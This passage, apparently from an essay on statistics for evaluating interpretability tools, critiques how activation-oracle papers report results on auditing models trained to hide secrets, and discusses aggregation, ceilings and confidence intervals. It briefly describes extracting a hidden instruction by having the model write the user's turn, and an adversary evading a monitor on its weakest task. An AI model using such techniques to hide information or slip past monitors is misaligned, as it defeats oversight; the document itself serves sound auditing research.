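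The side constraint task is the one the oracle lost to a text-only method, by about 38 points. The winning method has the model write the user's next message, starting from a few words that introduce the decoded secret. A model trained to hide the secret in the assistant's messages often reveals it when writing the user's.

The oracle leads other methods that read activations by 59 to 52. The strength of that evidence depends on what counts as an independent item. The earlier team's test set has 1,600 transcripts, and if all of them were independent, the unpaired interval would be at most ±3.4 points and the lead would be a win. But the transcripts contain only 20 different secret instructions. If success depended entirely on the instruction, the interval could be as wide as ±31 points. The actual interval lies between these extremes, and a clustered standard error would estimate it.

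The two methods also relied on language models of very different ability. Cywiński and colleagues gave the activation tools' output to a model with 8 billion parameters, which they chose because it could not decode Base64. The oracle is a version of the 70-billion-parameter target model, which could decode some Base64 even before it was trained to keep secrets. In principle the oracle could recover the encoded text from the activations and decode it itself, so some of the seven points may come from its greater ability to decode Base64.

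On the gender task, the oracle scored 97.0% or 99.5%, depending on which tokens supplied the activations. The best text-only score was 97.65%. The test set has 1,000 transcripts but only 100 different prompts. If each prompt is counted once, the unpaired interval is about ±3 to ±5 points, so the results don't show whether the oracle or the best text-only method is better with either choice of tokens. The oracle's 10-point lead over the best other activation method is much more certain.

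On the fine-tuning change task, the oracle and the older activation method both averaged about 2 out of 5, which the paper describes as a match. A score of 2 means roughly identifying the topic of the fine-tuning, such as finance, while 3 or more requires the agent to notice that something is wrong with the model. The researchers had mixed ordinary chat into the training data, and only one of the six models still misbehaved noticeably outside its topic, so they conclude that 2 is effectively the maximum.

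That conclusion may go slightly too far. The paper itself reports that the models kept their narrow habits, so an agent that asked about investments could have noticed risky advice and earned a 3. Still, if nearly every agent scores 2 because it can't score higher, equal scores are weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

Compared with the best baseline of any kind, the method probably wins on one of the three tasks that the headline counts as successes, and the data are insufficient to decide the other two. It loses on the fourth task by a large margin. "Match or exceed" doesn't convey the size of that loss, and "best method on 3 out of 4" is wrong for the fine-tuning task, where the paper reports a match. Karvonen and colleagues give the most accurate wording in their social-media thread, where they claim wins on two of the three secrets and a match on the fine-tuning task.

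The paper also treats an unresolved comparison as evidence of equality. Oracles with narrower training are within the standard error of the best older activation methods on all three secrets, and the paper calls them "already competitive", but a gap that small shows only that the test did not separate the methods.

### Ceilings and floors

A task has a ceiling when good methods all score near the maximum, and a floor when they all score near the minimum. Either can make unequal methods look tied. On the gender task, the text-only method scores 97.65%, so another method can beat it by at most 2.35 points. With a 3-point margin, even a perfect oracle would count as tied with it if the test set were large enough.

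Cywiński and colleagues tested their Taboo models with two kinds of prompt, ordinary requests for a hint and direct demands for the secret word. The table shows how often the guessing model named the word with the logit lens tokens, and how often it did so without them, which is the baseline.

| Prompts to the Taboo model | Transcript only (%) | Transcript and logit lens tokens (%) | Difference (points) |
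|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for a hint | 42.1 | 84.0 | +41.9 |
| Direct demands | 1.1 | 4.1 | +3.0 |

The tool and the models are the same in both rows. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct demand without using its secret, so the activations often do not contain the word. A team that ran only the direct demands might conclude that the logit lens adds almost nothing. The oracle comparison uses the direct demands, which makes its 21% more impressive but is weak evidence of how the methods rank when the secret is active.

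Some limits affect only one of the methods being compared. In a comment below the thread, one of the researchers gave a best guess at why the oracle did poorly on the side constraint. The target model had learned the task imperfectly, scoring about 50% on unseen instructions, so its activations may not have held the whole instruction. Text-only prompts, however, got the model to decode the instruction in full. If this guess is right, 59% may be close to the most that any method could have read from those activations. The loss still matters to an auditor choosing between methods, but it is weaker evidence that the oracle reads activations badly.

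A team can check for a floor or ceiling effect before it compares methods. It can run one method that should do well, such as an auditor told the secret, and one that should fail, such as an auditor that sees activations from a model with no secret. If their scores are close, the task cannot separate the methods in between, and the team should change the prompts or the grading scale.

### What the paper disclosed

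Most of the evidence against the headline comes from Karvonen and colleagues themselves. In their summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, they name the side constraint as the task they lost, explain that text-only prompting can extract the secret, and say where the baseline scores came from. In the paper, they give the full grading scale and warn that scores above 2 may be unattainable.

The tuning also favored the baselines. For each secret, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for the oracle, while the earlier team had tried every combination of ten assistant messages and ten openings for the user's reply on the Taboo and gender tasks. Both teams used validation data to choose among their options. In a related text-only technique, which begins the assistant's answer, scores on the gender task ranged from 44.6% to 88.0% across ten similar openings. With fewer attempts, the text-only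 baseline might have scored much lower, making the oracle's result look like a clear win.

The paper also describes asking an oracle which parts of a model's description of the film *Her* were unreliable. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were among the three errors the researchers had found. Asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. Because activations seemed to offer no clear advantage, the researchers did not make this one of their main tasks. One conversation is too little evidence for a verdict, but the paper openly reports a case of choosing tasks by their results. Later work, including *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested oracles on tasks that the oracles' developers had not chosen.

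## Combining tasks into one score

Teams that judge each task separately usually still want one number for the abstract. For the six-task table, that number could be +2 (the mean difference), 0 (the median difference) or "three wins out of six". These summaries differ because each discards different information.

In the formulas below, T is the number of tasks, xₜ is a method's score on task t, δₜ is the new method's score minus the baseline's on task t, and Σ means the sum over all tasks.

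### Plain, weighted and chance-adjusted means

The plain mean is

mean = (1/T) Σ xₜ

A large gain on one task can therefore cancel losses on several others. Task A's 20-point gain outweighs the combined 8-point loss on the other five.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) ranked 22 language models by their mean score on five tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 0.674, although other models had the best score on four of the five tests. A mean lead of 0.005 over five tests is 0.025 in total, so a lead of slightly more than 0.025 on one test could account for all of it.

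The plain mean suits a reader who expects to meet the tasks about equally often and values a point equally on each. Other readers can use a weighted mean, Σ wₜxₜ, with weights that add up to 1. An auditor who expects half the work to resemble task A and the rest to be split equally among tasks B to F would see a lead of 0.5 × 20 − 0.1 × 8 = 9.2 points. Weights can also change the winner. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared 16 image models on 19 tasks. The model in sixth place by plain mean came first when they gave most of the weight to tasks such as judging an object's orientation or depth.

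A chance-adjusted mean first puts every task on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

adjusted score = (x − chance) / (1 − chance)

Adjusting scores for guessing makes sense when guessing works better on some tasks than on others. An accuracy of 60% is close to guessing on yes-or-no questions but impressive when the answer is a secret word. The adjustment also changes how much each task counts toward the combined score. Every difference doubles on a yes-or-no task but barely changes on a task where guessing almost never works. If all six tasks were yes-or-no, the new method's lead would be 4 points. The lead would be 0.7 points if guessing failed only on task A, and 5.3 points if guessing worked only on task A.

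Longjohn and colleagues set the bottom and top of each task's scale at the lowest and highest scores they saw when resampling the test data, rather than setting the bottom at chance. This rescaling reversed the order of the two best models, whose scores went from 68.0 and 67.6 to 88.4 and 89.5.

### Median and interquartile mean

The median is the middle value, or the point halfway between the two middle values when the number of tasks is even. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest. Both limit the influence of a task with an extreme score.

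In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended the interquartile mean for comparing programs that learn to play video games. On their scale, 0 is random play and 1 is an average human, and two of the programs scored above 50 on a single game, James Bond. With 55 games, that one game adds more than 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as playing every game at human level. The median avoids this problem, but a program could score zero on almost half the games without changing its median. The interquartile mean would fall sharply in that case, and it varies less than the median when researchers repeat the training. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that the order of the programs depended on the aggregate, and they say which aggregate is best is an open question.

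Their advice carries over only partly to interpretability. They pool the scores from every training run on every game before trimming, which gives 260 scores for 26 games with ten runs each. With six tasks and one score each, trimming leaves only three tasks' worth of data. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so one task cannot dominate as completely as James Bond did.

With either aggregate, the team also has to decide whether to combine each method's scores across tasks and then subtract, or to subtract the scores on each task and then combine the differences.

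| Aggregate | Combine scores, then subtract (points) | Subtract, then combine (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Median | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Interquartile mean | +2.5 | −0.3 |
| Worst task | −1.0 | −6.0 |

(A quarter of six tasks is one and a half, so the interquartile mean here drops the most extreme value at each end and gives the next one half weight.)

The order doesn't affect the mean, but it matters for the other aggregates because sorting each method's scores separately can match up different tasks. For example, the new method's two middle scores come from tasks F and B, while the baseline's come from tasks C and B. The right-hand column compares the methods task by task, so it is the better guide to whether the new method tends to beat the baseline.

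The median and interquartile mean can mislead in the opposite direction from the mean, because they remove most of the influence of task A, the new method's only clear win. If someone wants the method for task A, a median difference of zero hides the result that matters most to them.

### Ranks, win counts and the worst task

A win count is the number of tasks with δₜ > 0. An average rank is (1/T) Σ rankₜ, where the best method on a task has rank 1. With two methods, the win count and average rank carry the same information. In the six-task table, each method has three wins and an average rank of 1.5.

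Both are useful when the tasks' scales can't sensibly be converted into each other, because they use only the order of the methods on each task. Their weakness is that they ignore the size of a win. If task A's lead were 1 point instead of 20, the wins would still be 3 to 3, but the mean difference would fall from +2 to −1.2. Karvonen and colleagues' "3 out of 4" has the same weakness, since their oracle's 38-point loss on the side constraint counts as only one lost task.

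A tiny difference, on the other hand, counts as a full win. Three more correct answers on task D, out of 1,200 items in the suite, would change the tally from 3–3 to 4–2 but move the mean by only 0.25 points. Xu and colleagues gave this sensitivity as one reason for replacing the mean win rate with the mean score on their leaderboard.

Their other reason was that a win rate depends on which models are compared. So does average rank. Suppose the team adds a weak older method that comes last on tasks A to D but ranks between the other two on E and F. The new method's average rank worsens to 1.83 while the baseline's stays at 1.5, so the baseline is now ahead even though neither method's scores have changed.

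An advantage of win rates is that they are hard to rig. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a leaderboard's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. On a leaderboard with 4,507 models and 24 tasks, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under the plain mean. But this protection may not carry over to a comparison of two methods, where a win rate is just a majority count. When models on the same leaderboard were ranked by majority, rigging it took only 12 tasks.

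The worst-task score, the minimum of δₜ, is −6 in the table. It suits cases where one failure makes a tool useless. For example, someone trying to evade a monitor can choose the kind of task where it is weakest. But the minimum of several noisy differences is too pessimistic, for the same reason that the best of k settings is too optimistic. On six tasks like these, two equally good methods would have a worst difference of about −3.5 points by chance.

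### Performance profiles

A performance profile shows the share of tasks on which a method scores above each level τ:

F(τ) = (number of tasks with xₜ > τ) / T

| Level | New method | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 5 of 6 tasks | 4 of 6 tasks |
| Above 65% | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Above 70% | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Above 75% | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve because it shows whether a method does fairly well on most tasks or extremely well on a few. In their data, one program led another at levels above twice human performance but trailed it at lower levels, a difference no single average would have shown.

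For the six-task table, though, the profile is a misleading comparison. The new method's curve is at or above the baseline's except between 58% and 59%, so the method looks better almost everywhere, even though it loses on half the tasks. Like the separate medians, the curves do not show which tasks make up each share.

A profile is a good way to see how often one method reaches a usable level, such as 70% accuracy. To compare two methods, a team can instead plot the profile of their differences. In the table, the new method is more than 5 points ahead on one task, more than 5 points behind on another, and within 5 points on the other four.

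### Mixed scales

Averaging scores on different scales can unintentionally let one task dominate. Suppose a team scores one task by AUC, one by accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and one with a language-model judge that grades answers from 1 to 5.

| Scale | New method | Baseline | Raw difference | Difference after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
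| Grade from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | +0.30 | +0.075 |
| Mean | 1.43 | 1.40 | +0.03 | −0.11 |

The new method has the higher raw mean because the grades cover a range of 4 while the other scores cover at most 1. The last column rescales the scores so that guessing gets 0 on the first two tasks and grades of 1 to 5 run from 0 to 1. The baseline then has the higher mean. Xu and colleagues similarly rescale their 1-to-10 grades before averaging.

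Putting scores on a common range does not guarantee that each task influences the average equally. If the judge gives no method more than 2 out of 5 on a task, scores on that task can't differ by more than 0.25 after rescaling, and the average will depend mostly on the other tasks.

Even yes-or-no tasks can be scored on incompatible scales. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) multiply a method's accuracy on positive examples by its accuracy on negative examples. A method that gets 80% of each right has an overall accuracy of 0.8 but scores 0.64 on this measure. Tossing a coin scores 0.25 on average and always answering "no" scores 0, so a team that wants to adjust for chance has to choose which kind of guessing to use as the baseline.

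### AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) introduces AObench, a suite for testing activation oracles, and uses it to compare training recipes. The full recipe uses new question-and-answer data, reads activations from several layers, trains on text the target model wrote, and adds the activations to the oracle more strongly. It raised the overall chance-adjusted score from +0.244 to +0.435. This gain is relative to an earlier oracle, not to probes or text-only methods.

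The choice of metric matters in such a suite. On the task of detecting whether a model is flattering the user, the original oracle has an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83, because it tends to answer "no" to every example but leans less strongly towards "no" when the right answer is yes. After chance adjustment, these scores become 0 and 0.66. Switching from accuracy to AUC on this task alone would raise a ten-task average by 0.066, about a third of the gain from the full recipe. A new oracle would therefore gain an unfair advantage if a team compared its AUC with an accuracy for the original oracle copied from another paper, but not if the team scored both by AUC, as Bauer and colleagues recommend.

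The suite's "hallucination" score, where higher is better, is itself an average of four tests:

- whether the oracle avoids saying something obviously wrong
- whether it identifies the subject of the problem
- whether it notices that necessary information is missing
- whether it can recover the numbers in a calculation

The last of these tests reading ability more than whether the oracle makes things up. If its score rose by 40 points while the other three fell by 5 each, the composite would rise by about 6 points, and a reader would conclude that the oracle was making less up.

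Bauer and colleagues report that hallucination at first got worse. They attribute this to the new question-and-answer data, which trained the oracle to make more specific claims, and these are easier to mark as false. The same change raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, so anyone following only that score would have missed the setback. Allowing for this effect, Bauer and colleagues describe a steady improvement from 68.8% to 84.6%. If 68.8% is the low point, the net improvement over the original oracle is smaller than those figures suggest.

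Their explanation is plausible, and the specificity score did rise over the full recipe, from 0.076 to 0.205. But a language model judges specificity, and the authors warn in the blog post *Building Better Activation Oracles* that this measure "might not be very useful".

A figure in the paper's appendix shows every task's score under every recipe, with a dot for each training run. According to the caption, most tasks improved and no single task drove the result, unlike in the six-task table. The arithmetic supports this, since AObench has at least ten tasks. If they count equally, raising one task from chance to a perfect score would add at most 0.1 to the average, about half the total gain.

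Some tasks may have stayed level or got worse even if "most tasks" improved. The overall score doesn't show these tasks. Readers can look for them in the figure, but they have to compare the first and last bars for each task. A sorted list of the differences would make any losses obvious.

Per-task results also help in judging a single part of the recipe. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that reading five neighbouring layers raises the overall score by about 0.05, with the largest gains on tasks about how fine-tuning changed a model. Its ICML abstract instead reports that oracles reading several layers did not do substantially better on such evaluations. The two versions may rest on different experiments, but a small average gain concentrated in one family of tasks could also support either description, depending on whether the reader cares about that family.

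### The minimum display

A team can prevent most of these problems by printing every task's paired difference, sorted by size, next to the aggregate. It should also show how the aggregate changes when it leaves out each task in turn:

mean without task t = (Σδ − δₜ) / (T − 1)

| Task | Paired difference and 95% interval (points) | Mean difference without this task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +20 (+12.9 to +27.1) | −1.6 |
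| B | +2 (−3.4 to +7.4) | +2.0 |
| C | +1 (−4.4 to +6.4) | +2.2 |
| D | −1 (−6.4 to +4.4) | +2.6 |
| E | −4 (−9.3 to +1.3) | +3.2 |
| F | −6 (−11.3 to −0.7) | +3.6 |
| **All six** | **+2.0** | **−1.6 to +3.6** |

The range in the bottom row is not a confidence interval, which would also have to allow for tasks that nobody ran.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, extends the idea to leaving out several tasks. The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal erases the winner's lead, here one in six, or 17%. Oh calls a lead fragile if the breakdown point is 20% or less, the winner is ahead on 60% of tasks or fewer, or the mean difference is at most 0.2 standard deviations of the task differences. The six-task table meets the first two conditions but just misses the third, at 0.21. Across ten public leaderboards, between 39% and 75% of the comparisons among leading models were fragile.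 The highest figure came from a forecasting leaderboard scored by squared error. Scoring the same models on the same data by absolute error lowered it to 62%, because squaring exaggerates the effect of an unusual dataset.

These thresholds are conventions, and a fragile lead may still be real. A specialised method would be expected to win by a lot on a few tasks and lose on the rest. The "fragile" label is a reason to describe the method as specialised rather than generally better.

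Leaving out one task at a time can also miss a problem when tasks are near-duplicates. Suppose the team splits task A into two similar tasks and leads by 20 points on both. The mean lead rises to 4.6 points and stays at 2.0 or more whichever task the team leaves out. Tasks that share a dataset or a test model should therefore be left out together, which here gives a mean lead of −1.6 again.

The display keeps the mean, which answers the usual objection that readers need one number. Someone choosing a tool doesn't want to study a table for every candidate, and a developer comparing twenty training recipes needs something to sort them by. Oh accepts that mean scores help people find good models, and objects only to treating the highest mean as proof that a model is better in general. An abstract can report the essentials in one sentence: "The new method led by 2.0 points on average over six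 tasks (range −6 to +20), but trailed by 1.6 points on average when its best task was excluded."

The single number can also lead to a worse choice, because people can use different interpretability methods for different tasks. Using the new method on task A and the baseline on the other five would give an average accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 69% for the new method alone and 67% for the baseline alone. A reader who has only the two averages would pick the new method for all six tasks.

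## Confidence intervals from a handful of tasks

The new method in the six-task table leads by 2 points on average. A team that repeated the comparison would get a different number. How different would depend on whether the team wrote new items for the same six tasks, retrained the new method from another seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), reworded the prompts, used a different language model as the grader, or picked six other tasks. A confidence interval covers only the kinds of change included in its calculation, so a narrow interval and a wide one can both be correct for the same lead.

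### Fixed tasks and random tasks

If the six tasks are the only ones of interest, statisticians call them fixed, and only the items can vary. The paired standard error sₜ is 3.6 points on task A and about 2.7 on each of the other five. With T tasks, the standard error of the mean lead is

SE = (1/T) · √(Σ sₜ²) = (1/6) · √(3.6² + 5 × 2.7²) ≈ 1.2 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.0 ± 2.3, or −0.3 to +4.3.

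If the six tasks stand for a wider population, statisticians call them random. The sample then consists of six differences, and what matters is how much they vary from task to task:

s = √(Σ(δₜ − 2)² / (T − 1)) = √(434 / 5) ≈ 9.3 points

SE = s / √T = 9.3 / √6 ≈ 3.8 points

With only six values, the right multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96 (explained below), which gives an interval of 2.0 ± 9.8, or −7.8 to +11.8. Both this interval and the one calculated with 1.96 contain zero, so whether the method is better on average is unresolved even for these six tasks, and much more so for tasks in general.

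Adding more items to each task would barely narrow the wider interval. The variance of the six differences is about 87, and random selection of items accounts for only about 8 of that. With unlimited items on the same six tasks, the interval would shrink from ±9.8 to about ±9.3. If the team instead spread its 1,200 items over 24 tasks of 50 items each, and the new tasks varied as much as the old ones, the interval would be about ±4.5. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) likewise takes the number of data sets as the sample size, however many examples each one contains.

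A reader with a particular job in mind needs a wider interval still, because one new task can land far from the average. If the differences follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the measured lead on a seventh task is

2.0 ± 2.57 × 9.3 × √(1 + 1/6) ≈ 2 ± 26 points

or −24 to +28. And if the true average lead really were 2 points, with this much variation between tasks, a team would need about 170 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it. For an average lead of 5 points it would need about 30.

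### Why few tasks break the usual tools

| Number of tasks | t multiplier for a 95% interval | Sign-test p if one method wins every task | Distinct bootstrap resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 0.125 | 35 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.063 | 126 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 0.031 | 462 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.002 | 92,378 |

The multiplier 1.96 is correct only when s is known almost exactly. With six tasks, s is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 23 points. The t distribution accounts for this uncertainty with a larger multiplier. With four tasks, intervals that use 1.96 contain the true mean about 86% of the time instead of 95%, even if the differences are normally distributed.

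It is hard to check whether they do. Demšar notes that the t-test needs normally distributed differences when there are fewer than about 30 data sets, but tests of normality have little power on so few. An outlier such as task A also causes a problem, because it raises the mean lead but also raises s, which widens the interval. If the lead on task A were 40 points instead of 20, the mean lead would be 5.3 points and the interval roughly ±18. No lead on task A, however large, would put the whole interval above zero.

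The sign test avoids both problems by counting wins. If two methods are equally good, each task is a coin toss, and the probability that one or the other wins all four tasks is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. A suite of four tasks therefore can't give a significant result at the 5% level with this test. Karvonen and colleagues' "3 out of 4" gives p = 0.625, even if all three successes count as wins. Demšar's table of critical values lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, although the exact p-value is 0.0625.

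Demšar argues against counting only significant wins and losses, using an extreme case. If one method beat another on each of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly, the count of significant wins would be zero, yet nobody would attribute the result to luck. In the six-task table, this way of counting gives one significant win and one significant loss before any correction.

He recommends comparing two methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the order of the differences as well as their signs. The team ranks the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks for each method. In the six-task table, the new method's wins have ranks 6, 3 and 1.5, and the baseline's have ranks 5, 4 and 1.5. Tasks C and D, at +1 and −1, tie for ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. Both sums are 10.5, so the test gives no evidence for either method. Task A would still have rank 6 if the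 new method led by 40 points on it.

Demšar's worked example uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare a decision tree with one tuned setting against an untuned one on 14 data sets. The rank sums are 93 and 12, and the difference is significant because the smaller sum is below the cutoff of 21. The test has more power than the sign test because it gives more weight to larger differences. But it assumes the differences are symmetric around their median, which is doubtful for a specialised method with one large win and several small losses. With four tasks, its smallest possible p-value is 0.125, the same as the sign test's.

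A bootstrap computes the interval by resampling instead of using a formula. The team draws six tasks at random from its six, with repeats allowed, computes the mean lead, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. On the six-task table it runs from −3.3 to +9.7, about a third narrower than the t interval. The narrower interval isn't really more precise, because resampling the same six tasks adds no information about other tasks. About a third of the resamples leave out task A, so the interval mostly reflects how often that one task is drawn. With four tasks there are only 35 distinct resamples, and drawing more often cannot add any.

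Clustered standard errors have a similar weakness. A team could treat each of the six tasks as a cluster, as Miller does with passages. The formula then gives a standard error of 3.5 points and an interval of ±6.8. This is much better than the ±2.4 from pooling all 1,200 items as if they were unrelated, but it is still too narrow because the formula assumes many independent clusters. Miller's example with the largest correction has 588 passages.

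Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly confidence intervals perform when problems come from few sources. One experiment used school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. A language model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from only ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were no wider with ten templates, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Bootstrapping whole templates raised this to 85%.

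Qiu also drew 40 programming problems from just two code repositories. Intervals from a bootstrap over repositories then contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because every resample contains the same repository and the interval has no width. Estimating the variation between sources from other, earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for average accuracy. An interpretability team with four tasks could take the spread from a larger published suite in the same way, if that suite compared similar methods.

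### Few items within a task

Normal approximations can also fail within a single task. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the "1.96 standard errors" rule for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with known true accuracies. The standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time for sets of 100 items, and less often for smaller sets. Bootstrap and clustered intervals were also too narrow on small test sets.

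The usual formula fails most visibly when accuracy is extreme. If a method gets 20 out of 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely is almost the same. Paired comparisons have the same problem. If two methods are right and wrong on exactly the same 20 items, the paired standard error is zero, and a careless analyst would conclude from only 20 items that the methods are tied.

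Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for most small comparisons. Their main simulations somewhat favour these intervals because they draw the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the standard ones. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items, so their disagreement with Miller mostly concerns small test sets. For 200 items and accuracies near 70%, the choice of interval matters much less than whether the tasks are treated as fixed or random.

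Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also ran simulations and advises against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The accompanying software does not print statistics for fewer than 15. The cutoff is partly a judgement call and applies to items, but few interpretability papers would meet it if it applied to tasks.

### Hierarchical models

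A hierarchical model includes both kinds of uncertainty. In its simplest form, each task has a true difference, the true differences vary around an overall mean, and the measured differences vary around the true ones because each task has a limited number of items. Fitting the model pulls each task's estimate towards the overall mean, more strongly for tasks with fewer items. In the six-task table, the tasks vary so much that the estimates would change little. Task A's estimate would fall from +20 to about +17.

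*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) presents a model for comparing two classifiers over many data sets. Demšar, a co-author, had recommended the signed-rank test ten years earlier, but the paper criticises it because it can never provide evidence that two classifiers are equivalent. The model estimates how likely it is that an unseen data set will favour one classifier, favour the other, or show a difference of less than one percentage point. It allows for outliers by assuming that the true differences follow a distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution. The results depended somewhat on how heavy the researchers expected those tails to be, so they built a range of expectations into the model.

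The UK AI Security Institute has released software for models of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, because the estimate for each group of items also uses data from the other groups. The models can also compare more than two methods. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a single model with random effects for questions or groups of questions reproduces Miller's paired and clustered formulas for two systems and extends them to any number of systems.

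With few tasks, though, stable estimates can come largely from the prior, the analyst's assumptions before seeing the data. Longjohn and colleagues give an example with two models and three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model A gets half the questions right on every task. Model B gets 115 of the 200 right on the small task and half on the other two. A bootstrap over questions gives an interval of −1.0 to 5.9 points for B's lead, while a hierarchical model gives 0.3 to 2.1 points. Longjohn and colleagues set up the example so that B really was better, and they present the hierarchical model's result as the right conclusion.

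But the prior set expected accuracy at 50% for A and 52.5% for B, with a weight equal to 4,000 questions on each task. If both models had answered exactly half of every task correctly, this prior would still have put B about 1.2 points ahead, close to the 1.3 points it gives with the actual data. A team that uses a hierarchical model on a handful of tasks should therefore report the result under several priors, including one that favours neither method. If the conclusion changes with the prior, there are not enough data to tell which method is better.

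### How large each source of variation is

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 100 software engineering assignments, with five runs of each, and reported two kinds of confidence interval. Run-to-run intervals, which cover only the variation between attempts by the same model, ranged from ±0.4 to ±1.9 points. Task-sampling intervals, which cover the choice of assignments, ranged from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points.

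Whether a comparison counts as a win can depend on which interval is used. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. By the run-to-run intervals alone, the 3.6-point gap is a win, because chance variation between runs would account for only about ±2.4 points (or ±2.9 with the larger multiplier needed for five runs). When Vrdoljak and colleagues resampled the assignments, the paired interval was −1.4 to +9.7 points, which includes zero, so the comparison is unresolved. Even that interval covers only more assignments of the same kind, not different kinds of work, because each assignment is a single piece of work, closer to an item than to a task in the six-task table.

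Papers that train their own interpretability tools often report an error bar over training seeds. Suppose a team trains its new method three times and gets mean leads of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 points. The 95% interval, with the multiplier 4.30, is 1.5 to 2.5, which excludes zero. It shows that retraining would give about the same lead on the same items in the same six tasks. Including task A helped all three copies equally, so the error bar doesn't show what the lead would be on other tasks. The dots for separate training runs in AObench's results have the same limit.

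Standard formulas also leave out the uncertainty that comes from prompts and graders. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined evaluations in which a language model grades the answers. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for the wording of the prompt and the choice of grader, so the true uncertainty was two to three times as large as reported. Adding items makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the score from one particular grader and prompt and contains the true value less and less often. The problem especially affects activation verbalizers, because their descriptions need a grader.

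Some interpretability methods produce a structure instead of a score, and that structure can also vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied methods that find circuits and return each as a set of connections. They used three small language models and three standard tasks: completing a sentence with the right person's name, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. For each combination, they drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the examples and reran the whole search on each. They then measured the overlap between pairs of circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

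| What changed | Mean overlap between circuits |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample of the same examples | 0.561 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections at an overlap of 0.561 and about 88% at 0.790. Oddly, new data changed the circuit less than resampling the old data did. This is probably because a bootstrap resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, with repeats replacing the rest, so it behaves like a smaller dataset. If so, 0.79 is the better estimate of the overlap a second team would find with its own examples. The paraphrasing figure excludes the verb task, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two.

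Méloux and colleagues traced part of the instability to the measured effects of individual connections, which are used to build the circuits and vary from input to input. When these effects were computed exactly in the smallest GPT-2 model, their standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With the fast approximation that most researchers use, it was often larger than the mean.

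Settings mattered even more than data in some cases. On the year task in one model, one choice of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.086, though both reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. The difference in size explains only part of this, since circuits with 10 and 28 connections can overlap by at most 0.36. The researchers tentatively suggest that authors call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap under resampling is above 0.8. Like the papers it criticises, the study covers few tasks, so its results on three tasks show that instability can be large but not how large it is for circuits in general.

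### Tasks are never a random sample

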